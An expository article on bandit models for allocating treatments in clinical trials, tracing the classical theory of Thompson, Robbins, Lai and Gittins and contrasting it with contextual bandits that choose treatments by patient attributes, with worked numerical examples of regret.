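# Contextual bandits for personalised treatment choice, compared with classical clinical-trial bandits

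## What problem are these models meant to solve?

A multi-armed bandit is a mathematical model of choosing repeatedly among options while still learning which is best. Lai and Siegmund (2018), in *Herbert Robbins*, trace the name to an imagined slot machine with several arms. Each arm pays out at its own unknown rate, and the player wants the largest total from a limited number of pulls. In the medical version, each pull is a patient, each arm is a treatment, and the payout is how well the patient does.

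Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1930s, mostly by assuming that all patients are alike and looking for the one treatment that is best for everyone. The classical theory of the mathematical statisticians Herbert Robbins and Tze Leung Lai rests on this assumption. A contextual bandit is a model for finding a rule that chooses a treatment based on what the doctor knows about the patient, without assuming that all patients are alike. Wang and Powell (2016) built such a model in *An optimal learning method for developing personalized treatment regimes* and tried it on data from knee replacements.

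### Treating patients while still learning

Patients with the same disease arrive one at a time. A doctor gives each of them one of several treatments, and nobody knows at the start which treatment works best. Donald Berry's *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025) describes the simplest case, with two treatments, an outcome of either success or failure, and each result known before the next patient arrives. The goal is to maximise the expected number of successes over all the patients.

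Each available treatment is an *arm*. The *outcome* is whatever the designers choose to measure, which need not be health. In Wang and Powell's knee study, an arm can be a physician or a care facility, and an episode of care is a success if its cost stays below a threshold. The doctor sees the outcome only for the treatment given. If a patient recovers on treatment A, nobody learns whether B would have done as well. The only way to find out about B is to give it to someone, who may be worse off for it.

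In a standard clinical trial, investigators randomise every patient with the same odds, usually equal for each treatment. Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe equal, fixed randomisation as the long-standing gold standard for preventing bias. It also makes the groups easy to compare. But it gives half the patients the worse treatment in a two-arm trial, and in a four-arm trial with one clearly best treatment, three quarters of the patients don't get it.

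*Response-adaptive randomisation* changes the odds of receiving each treatment as results come in, so that later patients have a better chance of getting what has worked so far. The probability that patient *i* gets treatment *k* depends on all the earlier allocations and responses, whereas in a fixed trial it is constant (Robertson, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*). To meet the US Food and Drug Administration's definition of an adaptive design, the changes must be "prospectively planned modifications" (quoted in Sklar, 2021, *Adaptive Experiments and a Rigorous Framework for Type I Error Verification*).

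Suppose ten patients have had each treatment, and seven recovered on A but only four on B. Giving the next patient A is *exploitation*: using the treatment that now looks best. Giving the next patient B is *exploration*: using a treatment in order to learn about it. Ten patients per arm is thin evidence, and B could still be the better drug. A doctor who only ever exploits may settle on the worse treatment after an unlucky start and never discover the mistake. A doctor who keeps exploring at equal odds is back in the fixed trial. Berry's words for the two aims are "earn" and "learn", and the trouble is that one treatment is often best for earning while a different one is best for learning. (Moving the odds can also cost statistical power, the chance that the trial detects a real difference.)

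### Updating beliefs after each patient

To balance the two aims, the doctor needs to measure the remaining uncertainty about how well each treatment works. Let $p$ be the unknown probability that a patient recovers on treatment A. A Bayesian statistician describes what is known about $p$ with a probability distribution, called the *prior* before any data are seen and the *posterior* once the data are taken into account.

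The simplest prior is the uniform one, which gives every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 the same weight. If $s$ patients then recover on A and $f$ do not, the probability of those results is proportional to $p^s(1-p)^f$. Multiplying by a flat prior leaves a curve of the same shape, which is a beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. Its mean is

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2},$$

and this is also the probability that the next patient on A recovers. So A starts at 1/2. One success lifts it to 2/3. A failure after that brings it back to 1/2, but the belief is no longer the one the doctor started with, because the distribution now bulges in the middle and extreme values of $p$ look unlikely.

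Berry uses a four-patient example to show when exploration is worthwhile. Treatments A and B both start with uniform priors. The first patient recovers on A and the second fails on A, so A's mean is 1/2, the same as that of the untried B. Patient three therefore has the same chance of recovery on either treatment, but the choice affects patient four. Another result on A would move its mean only to 3/5 or 2/5, while a first result on B would move B's mean to 2/3 or 1/3. If patient three gets B, half the time it succeeds and patient four also gets B, with a 2/3 chance of recovery; otherwise patient four gets A, with a 1/2 chance. Patient four's overall chance is then 7/12, or about 0.583. If patient three gets A instead, patient four's chance is 0.55. B is therefore the right choice for patient three, solely because it gives patient four a better chance of recovery.

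Averaged over all possible histories, the best strategy gives the four patients a success rate of 41/72, or about 0.569, compared with 0.5 for any scheme that ignores the results. (Berry prints 5/9, which is the value for three patients.) For 100 patients, Berry gives 0.649. The highest possible average is 2/3, which would require knowing from the start which treatment was better.

Those gains are larger than many real trials could achieve, because two success rates picked uniformly between 0 and 1 differ by about 33 percentage points on average, and competing treatments are often much closer. In one case that Robertson and colleagues simulated for the 2023 review, the treatments work in 35% and 25% of patients. Equal randomisation then gives a 30% success rate, and giving everyone the better treatment gives 35%. In a trial of 200 patients, no strategy can therefore be expected to produce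 more than ten more successes than equal randomisation.

### How many patients the decision affects

Exploring on the last patient helps no one, because there are no later patients to benefit from the result. How much exploration is worthwhile therefore depends on the *patient horizon*, the number of present and future patients whose treatment the decisions will affect. Berry credits the idea to the statisticians Anscombe and Colton, who came to it independently. In the version Berry describes, some of the patients take part in the trial and everyone after them gets whichever treatment did better in it.

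Berry contrasts a common disease with a very rare one. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, and even Berry accepts that a conventional trial with hundreds or thousands of patients comes close to the right answer there, because so many later patients benefit from a firm result. Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal inherited disorder, affects fewer than 50 newborns a year in the United States, so there is hardly anyone outside a trial to benefit. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* also concludes that when a trial includes a large share of everyone with the disease, the priority should be treating those people well. Knee replacement, by contrast, is performed more than 600,000 times a year in the United States, so many later patients could benefit from a trial. Wang and Powell allow the horizon, meaning the number of patients to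 be treated, to be unknown, or infinite for a condition that keeps recurring in the population.

### Thompson and Robbins

William R. Thompson of Yale started this field with *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another* (1933), which proposed giving each of two treatments to a share of patients equal to the current probability that it is the better one. In *On the Theory of Apportionment* (1935), Thompson contrasted this with the usual practice of making no distinction between the treatments up to some point and then dropping one.

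If we start again from uniform priors and see one success on A and one failure on B, the probability that A is better is 5/6. The next patient therefore gets A with probability 5/6 and B with probability 1/6. The chance that this patient gets the worse treatment is $2 \times \frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{6}$, about 28%, compared with 50% with a fair coin. Always giving A would cut it to 17%, but then B would never be tried again. Thompson did not think the rule was the best possible, but hoped it would save many people "otherwise sacrificed to the inferior treatment".

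Thompson tested the rule by shaking ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate, in a cut-down cardboard box lid. The bearings lined up at random, and this decided each allocation. In four runs of 40 imaginary patients, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. The useless treatment went to 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients, where equal allocation would have given it to 20. In two runs of 100 patients, the treatments failed three quarters and half of the time, and the worse one went to 23 and 14 patients. Two runs prove very little, but both gave the worse treatment to fewer than the 50 patients who would have received it under equal allocation, as Thompson intended.

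Robbins posed the general problem in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). An experimenter may draw $n$ observations from two populations, such as coins, urns, seed varieties or treatments, whose means are unknown. The experimenter must choose which population to sample each time so that the expected sum of the observations is as large as possible, but does not have to decide at the end which population is better.

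Robbins judged a sampling rule by what it loses "due to ignorance of the true state of affairs", meaning the gap between the better of the two means and the average actually obtained. The modern name is *regret*, and the usual form adds it up over all patients. If $\mu_a$ is the mean outcome on arm $a$ and $Y_i$ is the outcome of patient $i$, then

$$R_n = n \max_a \mu_a - E\left[Y_1 + Y_2 + \dots + Y_n\right].$$

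In the example with success rates of 35% and 25%, equal randomisation of 200 patients has a regret of 70 − 60 = 10 successes.

Robbins first examined the rule of staying with a treatment after a success and switching after a failure. In the long run, this yields at most 17.2 fewer successes per hundred patients than always giving the better treatment, whatever the two success rates are. Picking a treatment at random and keeping it can yield 50 fewer. Robbins then described a rule whose average loss per patient shrinks to zero. It gives the treatment with the better record so far, except at preset, increasingly rare times when each treatment must be tried. Lai and Robbins later worked out how slowly the total loss, or regret, can grow.

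### How trial researchers took it

Clinical trialists mostly did not adopt bandit designs. Berry published the 0.649 figure in 1973 to interest them in these designs, and kept publishing partly for that purpose. "On that score I failed miserably," Berry wrote in the 2025 retrospective. Biostatisticians called Berry naive about clinical trials, and Berry now agrees. Trialists held randomisation sacrosanct, and they avoided the awkwardness of watching one arm do worse by staying blind to the results as they came in. Berry thinks the blinding was itself unethical. When a national cancer trials group made Berry its lead statistician for breast cancer in 1990, the oncologist Craig Henderson "objected rather strenuously", though Henderson later became a friend and supported the approach.

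A poor early example discouraged the use of adaptive methods. In 1985 investigators used an adaptive rule to compare ECMO, an artificial lung, with conventional care for critically ill newborns. All eleven babies given ECMO lived, and the one given conventional care died. Robertson and colleagues report in the 2023 review that people still cite this trial as a reason to avoid the method, and they quote one paper that advises anyone offered it to "Just Say No". Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, found no further trial of this kind for eighteen years, and only 65 in total up to October 2023.

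Berry has a stake in this dispute because his consulting firm, Berry Consultants, designs such trials. But others describe uptake in much the same way. In *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) observed that clinical trials had become the typical motivating example in bandit theory, yet trialists used hardly any of the theory. Opinion has since softened, and in the 2026 editorial, Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues describe a debate that is now more about how and when to adapt than whether to adapt at all.

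### Which treatment, and for whom

In all the examples so far, each treatment has the same success rate for every patient. Doctors usually also know something about the individual patient. The *context* is the set of attributes of the current patient that the doctor knows before choosing a treatment. Wang and Powell give disease stage, medical history and genomic information as examples, and they criticise the earlier clinical-trial bandits for ignoring such attributes. A *treatment rule*, also called a policy or treatment regime, is a function that takes a context and returns a treatment.

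Some made-up numbers show what that can cost. Half the patients are under 65 and half are older, and the success rates are these:

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A for everyone | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Treatment B for everyone | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| A under 65, B from 65 | 80% | 70% | 75% |

A doctor who gives everyone A has no regret at all by the formula above, since A is the best single treatment. The same doctor loses 15 successes per hundred patients against the best rule. A figure for regret therefore means little until one knows the benchmark. For a contextual bandit the benchmark is usually the best rule. If $\mu(a, x)$ is the mean outcome of treatment $a$ for patients with context $x$, and patient $i$ has context $x_i$ and gets treatment $a_i$, the regret is

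$$R_n^{\text{rule}} = E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\max_a \mu(a, x_i) - \mu(a_i, x_i)\right)\right].$$

When every patient has the same context, the two formulas agree, and *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decision Making for Expensive Cost Functions* (2017) notes that the contextual problem then reduces to the context-free bandit. When contexts differ, the contextual bandit is meant to find the patients for whom each treatment is best, whereas the context-free bandit is used only to find the best treatment overall.

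## How do classical bandit rules assign treatments when all patients are assumed alike?

Robbins's 1952 rule tries each treatment at preset times that become increasingly rare, but Robbins did not specify how rare they should be. The best schedule depends on how much the treatments differ in effectiveness, which the doctor does not know. In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) instead used the results so far to decide when to try a treatment again. They also worked out the smallest regret that any generally reliable rule can have when the number of patients is very large, and proved that their rule attains it.

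### The model

There are $k$ treatments. Treatment $j$ has one unknown parameter, $\theta_j$, which determines the distribution of its outcomes. The doctor knows the type of distribution but not $\theta_j$. If the outcome is success or failure, $\theta_j$ is the success rate. Lai and Robbins also consider normally distributed outcomes with a known variance, Poisson-distributed counts, and a case with heavier tails.

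Patients are "alike" in the sense that all outcomes are independent and every outcome on treatment $j$ is drawn from the same distribution. Individual patients can still differ. Old and young patients, for example, can arrive in random order as long as the mix stays the same, because the success rate is then an average over the mix. The assumption fails if, say, later patients are sicker than earlier ones.

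Write $\mu_j$ for the mean outcome on treatment $j$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these means, and $T_n(j)$ for the number of the first $n$ patients who get treatment $j$. The regret from the previous section then becomes

$$R_n = \sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\mu^*} (\mu^*-\mu_j)\,E[T_n(j)].$$

The expected loss for each patient given an inferior treatment is the gap in average outcome between that treatment and the best one, so an assignment rule affects the total loss only through how many patients get each inferior treatment.

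### How few patients can get the worse treatment?

A doctor who always gives A has no regret at all when A happens to be the best treatment, so no useful lower bound can cover every rule. Lai and Robbins therefore consider only rules whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $n$, such as $n^{0.1}$ or $n^{0.01}$, whatever the true parameters are. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, explain that this condition excludes rules that do very well in some situations at the price of doing very badly in others. For every rule that meets it,

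$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{R_n}{\log n}\;\ge\;\sum_{j:\,\mu_j<\mu^*}\frac{\mu^*-\mu_j}{I(\theta_j,\theta^*)}.$$

Here log is the natural logarithm and $\theta^*$ is the parameter of the best treatment. Regret must eventually grow at least as fast as $\log n$ times the sum on the right.

The quantity $I(\theta_j,\theta^*)$ is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It measures how quickly the outcomes on treatment $j$ build up evidence that its parameter is $\theta_j$ and not $\theta^*$. For success or failure it is

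$$I(\theta,\lambda)=\theta\log\frac{\theta}{\lambda}+(1-\theta)\log\frac{1-\theta}{1-\lambda}.$$

Suppose A works in 70% of patients and B in 50%. A recovery on B is 0.71 times as likely at a 50% rate as at a 70% rate, and a failure is 1.67 times as likely. Because half the patients on B recover, the logarithms of those two ratios average about 0.087. The evidence against a 70% rate therefore typically grows by a factor of $e^{0.087}$, or about 1.09, per patient on B. After 79 such patients, the evidence for 50% over 70% is roughly 1,000 to 1.

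For $n = 1{,}000$ patients, $\log n$ is 6.9, and dividing by 0.087 gives about 79 patients on B, the worse treatment. At 0.2 successes lost per patient, that is about 16 lost successes. An equal split would put 500 patients on B and lose 100 successes. Each tenfold increase in $n$ adds only about 26 patients on B and five lost successes.

The theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing at $n = 1{,}000$. The formula can fail badly for small numbers. In the earlier trial of 200 patients, with success rates of 35% and 25%, the divergence is only 0.023, and the same calculation puts 228 patients on the worse treatment, more than the trial's total.

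### Why the worse treatment has to keep coming back

A good rule can never permanently stop assigning B. Lai and Robbins prove this by changing one parameter. They keep A's success rate at 70% and consider a second case in which B's is slightly higher. B is now the better treatment, so a reliable rule must give it to nearly everyone. In this second case, the chance that only a few dozen of $n$ patients get B must be tiny, not much more than $1/n$.

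The doctor can distinguish the true world from the imagined one only by the results on B. After $m$ patients on B, those results are typically about $e^{0.087m}$ times as likely in the true world as in the imagined one. So the probability that the doctor gives up on B after $m$ patients is at least $e^{-0.087m}$ times as large in the imagined world as in the true one. If the doctor has a fair probability of doing this in the true world when $m$ is clearly below $\log n/0.087$, the probability in the imagined world is far more than the condition allows. The probability that the doctor gives B to at least about $\log n/0.087$ patients must therefore tend to 1.

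The retrials become rare. If the number of patients on B follows $\log n/0.087$, it goes up by one each time $n$ grows by 9%. The next patient on B comes about 90 patients later after the first 1,000 patients, and about 900 later after the first 10,000.

### The 1985 rule

Lai and Robbins then describe a rule that attains the bound. It compares the leading treatment with each of the others in turn.

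1. Give each treatment to one patient.
2. After $n$ patients, find the *leader*. This is the treatment with the highest observed mean among those that have gone to at least a fraction $\delta$ of the patients. The doctor fixes $\delta$ in advance, somewhere below $1/k$, so that no treatment can lead on the strength of two or three lucky patients.
3. Take the treatments in a fixed rotation, one per patient. The treatment whose turn it is becomes the *challenger*.
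4. Calculate an *upper confidence bound* (UCB) for the challenger, which is an optimistic estimate of its mean. If the bound is at least as high as the leader's observed mean, give the next patient the challenger. Otherwise give the leader.

For success or failure, the doctor can find the bound by starting at the challenger's observed success rate and moving upwards until the divergence from the observed rate reaches $(\log n)/m$, where $m$ is the number of patients who have had the challenger. (Lai and Robbins allow other thresholds that behave in the same way for large $n$.)

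Suppose 200 patients have been through the trial, with 105 recoveries out of 150 on A, or 70%, and 25 out of 50 on B. The threshold is $5.3/50 = 0.106$, which puts B's upper bound at about 72%. This is above A's 70%, so B gets the next patient when its turn comes. If B instead had 35 recoveries out of 70 and A's rate were still 70%, B's upper bound would be about 69% and the patient would get A. The switch happens at $\log 200/0.087$, or about 61 patients on B. This is the same expression as in the lower bound, which is why the rule can attain that bound. Because $\log n$ grows with $n$, B is eventually tried again.

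### Lai's index for a known number of patients

The rotation makes the 1985 rule a little awkward. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, credit Lai with the first UCB rule without the rotation. Lai (1987), in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, gives each treatment a number, called an *index*, and assigns the next patient the treatment with the highest index. For this version, the doctor must know the patient horizon $N$ at the start.

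Lai (2001), in *Sequential Analysis*, explains where the index comes from. Imagine just two treatments, one with a known mean and the other with an unknown mean. The best strategy is to give the unknown treatment until its estimated mean plus a bonus falls below the known mean, and then to switch for good. Lai worked out an approximate formula for that bonus and applied it to every treatment. For normally distributed outcomes with standard deviation $\sigma$, the index of treatment $a$ is

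$$\hat\mu_a+\frac{\sigma\,h(n_a/N)}{\sqrt{n_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the observed mean and $n_a$ is the number of patients who have had the treatment. The function $h$ is about 2.9 when one patient in a thousand has had the treatment, and it falls to zero when all $N$ have. Ren and Zhang study a simpler version with $\sqrt{2\log(N/n_a)}$ in place of $h$, in which the logarithm never drops below 1. (They count $N$ from the point at which each treatment has had one patient, a difference that hardly matters here.)

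The table gives the bonus for $N = 1{,}000$, in standard deviations of the outcome. The second column is for a rule that replaces $h$ with $\sqrt{2\log N}$, which does not depend on how many patients have had the treatment.

| Patients on the treatment so far | Constant $\sqrt{2\log N}$ | Ren and Zhang's version | Lai's $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
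| 50 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

Under the constant rule, the bonus shrinks only because a larger sample gives a more precise mean. Under Lai's index it shrinks faster, because once a large share of the $N$ patients have had a treatment, fewer patients remain who could benefit from knowing more about it. By the time half of the patients have had the treatment, Lai's bonus is less than a fifth of the constant rule's.

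A treatment's index also stays the same while patients receive other treatments, because Lai's index accounts for the whole horizon from the first patient. In the 1985 rule, by contrast, the upper bound of a treatment that is not being used rises with $\log n$. Lai proved that his index rule attains the best possible regret as $N$ grows, both for fixed success rates and on average over a wide range of priors. It also performed very well in simulations with moderate $N$.

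### Guarantees for a finite number of patients

Ren and Zhang supply what the 1985 theorem lacks, namely upper limits on regret that hold for a given number of patients. They assume normally distributed outcomes with a variance no greater than a known $\sigma^2$. Let $\Delta_a$ be the gap between treatment $a$ and the best one, and let $T'$ be the number of patients still to come after each treatment has had one. With the constant bonus, the regret over those $T'$ patients is at most

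$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\sigma^2(2\log T'+c)}{\Delta_a},$$

where $c$ is no more than 4 from 100 patients upwards and no more than 3 from 200. For normal outcomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence is $\Delta_a^2/2\sigma^2$, so the leading term, $2\sigma^2\log T'/\Delta_a$, is exactly the Lai–Robbins limit.

If two treatments' means are half a standard deviation apart and 1,000 patients are still to come, the guaranteed maximum loss across all patients is about 34 standard deviations. The Lai–Robbins formula gives 28, and an equal split loses 250.

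For their version of Lai's index, Ren and Zhang prove a limit of

$$\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\sigma^2\left(2L_a+1+\varepsilon_a\right)}{\Delta_a}.$$

$L_a$ is roughly the logarithm of $T'\Delta_a^2/\sigma^2$, with a small downward correction, and $\varepsilon_a$ is at most 14.8. In the same example the bound is about 48, which is weaker than the bound for the constant bonus, even though $2L_a$ (8.4) is smaller than $2\log T'$ (13.8). The difference comes from $\varepsilon_a$, taken here as 14.8, which covers the worst case in the proof and shrinks to zero as $T'\Delta_a^2/\sigma^2$ grows. The weaker bound is not evidence that Lai's index does worse in practice.

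Both guarantees have the gap in the denominator, so they are weak when the treatments have similar effects. In the example with 1,000 patients, if the gap were below about 0.18 standard deviations, even the better guarantee would allow a larger loss than equal randomisation causes.

Regret is also an average, and Fan and Glynn show that a rule with low regret can occasionally do very badly. When a rule attains the Lai–Robbins bound, the chance that it loses more than some large amount $x$ falls only about as fast as $1/x$ for essentially all continuous outcomes. This usually happens because the best treatment does poorly by chance on its first few patients and the doctor then hardly uses it. In their analysis of UCB rules, doubling the exploration makes the chance of such a loss fall about as fast as $1/x^2$, but also raises average regret.

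A rule can also do well in a trial of limited size without attaining the bound. *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a rule that adds some imaginary patients, mostly successes, to each treatment's record and then always gives the treatment with the best adjusted success rate. If the number of imaginary patients is fixed, the rule sometimes gets stuck on the worse treatment, and the regret then grows in proportion to $n$. But with suitably chosen numbers of imaginary patients, it matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading rules across a wide range of simulated horizons. Over a finite horizon, the exploration needed to keep reducing the chance of a permanent mistake can add more regret than the mistake would.

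### A trial first, then everyone else

In 1980 Lai, Levin, Robbins and Siegmund studied the patient-horizon model that Anscombe had proposed in 1963. There are $N$ patients in all. The doctor first treats $n$ pairs of them in a trial, giving one patient in each pair treatment A and the other treatment B. The remaining $N-2n$ patients all get the treatment that did better in the trial.

The difference in outcome within each pair is normally distributed with mean $\delta$ and variance 1. During the trial, one patient in each pair gets the worse treatment. After it, everyone does if the trial picked the wrong winner. With a fixed number of pairs, the expected loss is therefore

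$$|\delta|\left[\,n+(N-2n)\,\Phi(-|\delta|\sqrt n)\right],$$

where $\Phi(-|\delta|\sqrt n)$ is the probability, under the normal distribution, of picking the wrong winner. A longer trial raises the first term and lowers the second. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and $N$ is 1,000, the loss is smallest with about 24 pairs. The other 952 patients then get the wrong treatment with a probability of 0.7%. If $N$ is 100,000, the best trial has only about 57 pairs, so a horizon a hundred times as long calls for a trial little more than twice the size.

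In practice, $\delta$ is unknown. Lai's 2001 review describes how the four statisticians dealt with this. After each pair they re-estimate $|\delta|$, calculate the best trial size for that estimate, and stop once the trial has reached it. Anscombe had suggested a simpler rule, which is to stop after $k$ pairs if the one-sided p-value is at most $k/N$. The p-value is the chance of seeing at least as large a difference in that direction if the treatments were equally good. Anscombe's rule requires much stronger evidence when the decision affects more people. After 24 pairs, the p-value must be at most 0.024 when $N$ is 1,000, but at most 0.00024 when $N$ is 100,000.

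Anscombe expected this rule to be close to the exact Bayesian solution. Later computations showed that it isn't, but in the 1980 study, Anscombe's rule, the Bayesian rule and the new one all did about as well as a fixed-size trial whose size was chosen optimally with $|\delta|$ known, even with a horizon of only 100 patients. All these rules are designed to give as many patients as possible the better treatment, not to establish a difference at a stated error rate. Lai and Liao proposed a design for that second problem in 2012.

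### The Gittins index

The problem had a reputation for being hard. Sklar repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story that it exhausted Allied scientists so much in the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

John Gittins found an exact Bayesian solution to one version of this problem in the 1970s. In that version, the doctor starts with a separate prior for each treatment, the sequence of patients never ends, and each patient's outcome counts for slightly less than the one before, by a constant factor. The best strategy is to compute an index for each treatment from its own results and the discount factor alone, and to give the treatment with the highest index. Lai's 2001 review shows that this index, too, is an estimated mean plus a bonus for uncertainty. But because distant patients count for almost nothing,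 the best strategy can settle permanently on the wrong treatment. *Local Indices Are Not Enough* (Gore and Kalyanakrishnan, 2026) proves that no index can keep regret down to the order of $\log n$ in every case if it uses only a treatment's own record and changes only when a patient gets that treatment. This result does not apply to Lai's 1987 index, which also uses the horizon.

### Where the patient's attributes are missing

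In Lai and Robbins's model, the outcome $y$ of patient $i$ on treatment $j$ has density $f(y;\theta_j)$, where $\theta_j$ is the treatment's parameter. This density does not depend on the patient's context $x_i$.

Lai and Robbins also define an allocation rule without patient attributes, requiring the choice for patient $n$ to depend only on the earlier treatments and outcomes, $a_1, y_1, \dots, a_{n-1}, y_{n-1}$. The doctor may not use $x_n$, so two different people who arrive at the same point in the trial must get the same treatment, or the same odds of each treatment if the rule is random. The benchmark $\mu^*$ is also the same for every patient. In the 1980 model, patient attributes would belong in $\delta$, but $\delta$ is the same for every pair.

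All the assumptions of the 1985 theorem can hold even when age matters. They hold in the earlier example of patients under and over 65, with overall success rates of 60% on A and 55% on B, if the two age groups arrive in random order. For 10,000 patients, the asymptotic formula puts about 1,790 on B, a loss of about 90 successes compared with giving everyone A. That loss grows with $\log n$, so it soon becomes negligible per patient. Ignoring age loses a further 15 successes per hundred patients, and more data does not reduce this loss. Lai later worked on bandits with covariates, the statistical term for patient attributes such as age.

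## What changes when the best treatment may differ from patient to patient?

Lai helped build both the classical and the contextual theory, so the two models do not belong to separate schools of statisticians. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Covariates* (Kim, Lai and Xu, 2021) presents the contextual problem as a parallel to the one Lai and Robbins solved in 1985, and Sklar, Shih and Lavori (2021) describe Lai's methods as central to using contextual bandits in health care. The contextual model is newer than the classical one, which Robbins posed in 1952, but the statistician Michael Woodroofe published a simple version in 1979, six years before the Lai–Robbins theorem.

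### The contextual problem

Before choosing a treatment for patient $i$, the doctor sees a context $x_i$. The choice may depend on $x_i$ and on all earlier contexts, treatments and outcomes. Kim and colleagues assume the contexts are independent and come from the same distribution. Each treatment $a$ still has its own unknown parameter $\theta_a$, but the outcome now has density $f(y;\theta_a,x_i)$, so its mean $\mu(a,x_i)$ can vary from patient to patient.

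The best treatment rule gives a patient with context $x$ the treatment $a^*(x)$ that has the highest mean outcome for that context. If there are only finitely many contexts, the regret against this rule is

$$R_n^{\text{rule}}=\sum_x\sum_a\left[\mu(a^*(x),x)-\mu(a,x)\right]E[T_n(a,x)],$$

where $T_n(a,x)$ is the number of patients with context $x$ who get treatment $a$. (For a continuous attribute, such as blood pressure, an integral replaces the sum over $x$.) In the classical formula, each inferior treatment has a single gap. Here the gap depends on the patient too, and a treatment can have a large gap for one patient and none for the next.

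Let $X$ be the context of a randomly chosen patient. The new regret exceeds the classical regret $R_n$ by

$$R_n^{\text{rule}}-R_n=n\left(E\left[\max_a\mu(a,X)\right]-\max_a E[\mu(a,X)]\right).$$

The term in brackets is the average gain from choosing the best treatment for each patient instead of the best single treatment for all. It is zero if one treatment is best for everyone and positive otherwise. It does not depend on how the doctor assigns treatments, so improving a context-free bandit cannot reduce it.

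### Two groups with opposite needs

Suppose that in the earlier example of patients under and over 65, treatment B works in 80% of the older group instead of 70%.

| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients | Successes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A for everyone | 80% | 40% | 60% | 600 |
| Treatment B for everyone | 40% | 80% | 60% | 600 |
| A under 65, B from 65 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 800 |

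A and B now have the same overall success rate, so giving everyone A, giving everyone B and tossing a coin all produce about 600 successes per 1,000 patients. A context-free bandit therefore has zero regret by the classical formula, whichever treatments it chooses. A conventional trial that reported only the overall rates would suggest that the choice of treatment hardly matters, but the choice changes every patient's chance of success by 40 percentage points. The best rule chooses by age and produces 800 successes. Its regret by the classical formula is −200, because the formula compares it with the best single treatment, which produces about 600.

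The obvious remedy is to run a separate classical bandit in each age group. With 500 patients per group, the Lai–Robbins formula puts about 16 patients in each group on the wrong treatment, at a cost of 0.4 successes each. That is about 13 lost successes in total, which leaves 787 of the possible 800. (The formula is only a rough guide for so few patients.)

Learning which treatment is better loses some successes in each group. If all 1,000 patients belonged to one group with success rates of 80% and 40%, the same formula would give a loss of about 7 successes instead of 13. The extra 6 are few compared with a gain of 200. But if A works in 70% of patients and B in 50%, whatever their age, splitting the patients by age raises the loss from about 16 successes to about 29 and gains nothing.

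The problem quickly gets worse with more attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 groups, so a trial of 1,000 patients would have fewer than one patient per group on average. To use that many attributes, the doctor needs a belief model that lets them use results from one group when choosing treatments for another.

### Testing can wait for the right patient

In a context-free bandit, a doctor gains nothing by waiting to test a treatment that looks inferior, because the next patient is no different. Kim and colleagues point out that in a contextual bandit, a treatment inferior for this patient may be the best for a later one. If treatment A looks poor for a 75-year-old, the doctor can wait to learn about it until a 50-year-old arrives for whom it looks best.

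An ordinary UCB rule misses this opportunity. It adds a bonus to A's estimate because the estimate is uncertain, and if the bonus is large enough, the 75-year-old gets A. Kim and colleagues replace the bonus with the following procedure:

1. Estimate the mean outcome of each remaining treatment for the current patient's context.
2. Group together the treatments whose estimates are within a small margin of the highest. Sklar gives the margin as $\sqrt{2(\log t)/t}$ for patient $t$, which is 0.30 for the 100th patient and 0.04 for the 10,000th.
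3. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, pick a treatment at random from this leading group. With the small remaining probability $\varepsilon$, pick one of the others.
4. Rule out a treatment when a statistical test finds it significantly worse for the current context.

Their theory shows that waiting can reduce the loss among patients for whom A is best. If B is best for some other patients, the doctor can learn about B from them, so B does not cause a growing loss among the patients who should get A. A third treatment, C, that is best for nobody still causes a loss among them that grows with $\log n$, as in the Lai–Robbins bound.

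This works only if the results on B in one kind of patient are informative about B in another. Separate bandits for each age group don't share results, so a thousand successes on B in older patients would leave the doctor as unsure as before about B in younger ones.

### Woodroofe's model and the patients near the boundary

Woodroofe's model has a standard treatment with known results and a new treatment with one unknown parameter, $\theta$. Only one patient attribute $x$ matters, such as disease severity. On average, a patient does better on the new treatment by $x-\theta$, so the best rule is to give it to everyone with $x$ above $\theta$.

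The simplest approach is to estimate $\theta$ and always act as if the estimate were correct. Statisticians call this rule *myopic* or *greedy* because it involves no deliberate exploration. Woodroofe proved that it is asymptotically optimal when later patients count almost as much as the current one. Each result on the new treatment is equally informative about $\theta$, whatever the patient's $x$. Patients with very high $x$ should get the new treatment under any plausible value of $\theta$, so their results provide this information without anyone receiving a worse treatment for the sake of learning. Woodroofe's assumptions ensure that such patients keep arriving.

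Goldenshluger and Zeevi (2009), in *Woodroofe's One-Armed Bandit Problem Revisited*, removed the prior and the discounting and studied the worst-case regret over $n$ patients. They could not prove that the myopic rule attains the best possible rate, and in their simulations it did worse than two rules that explore a little. One of these also gives the new treatment to patients slightly below the estimated threshold, and the other also gives it at preset times, as Robbins's 1952 rule does.

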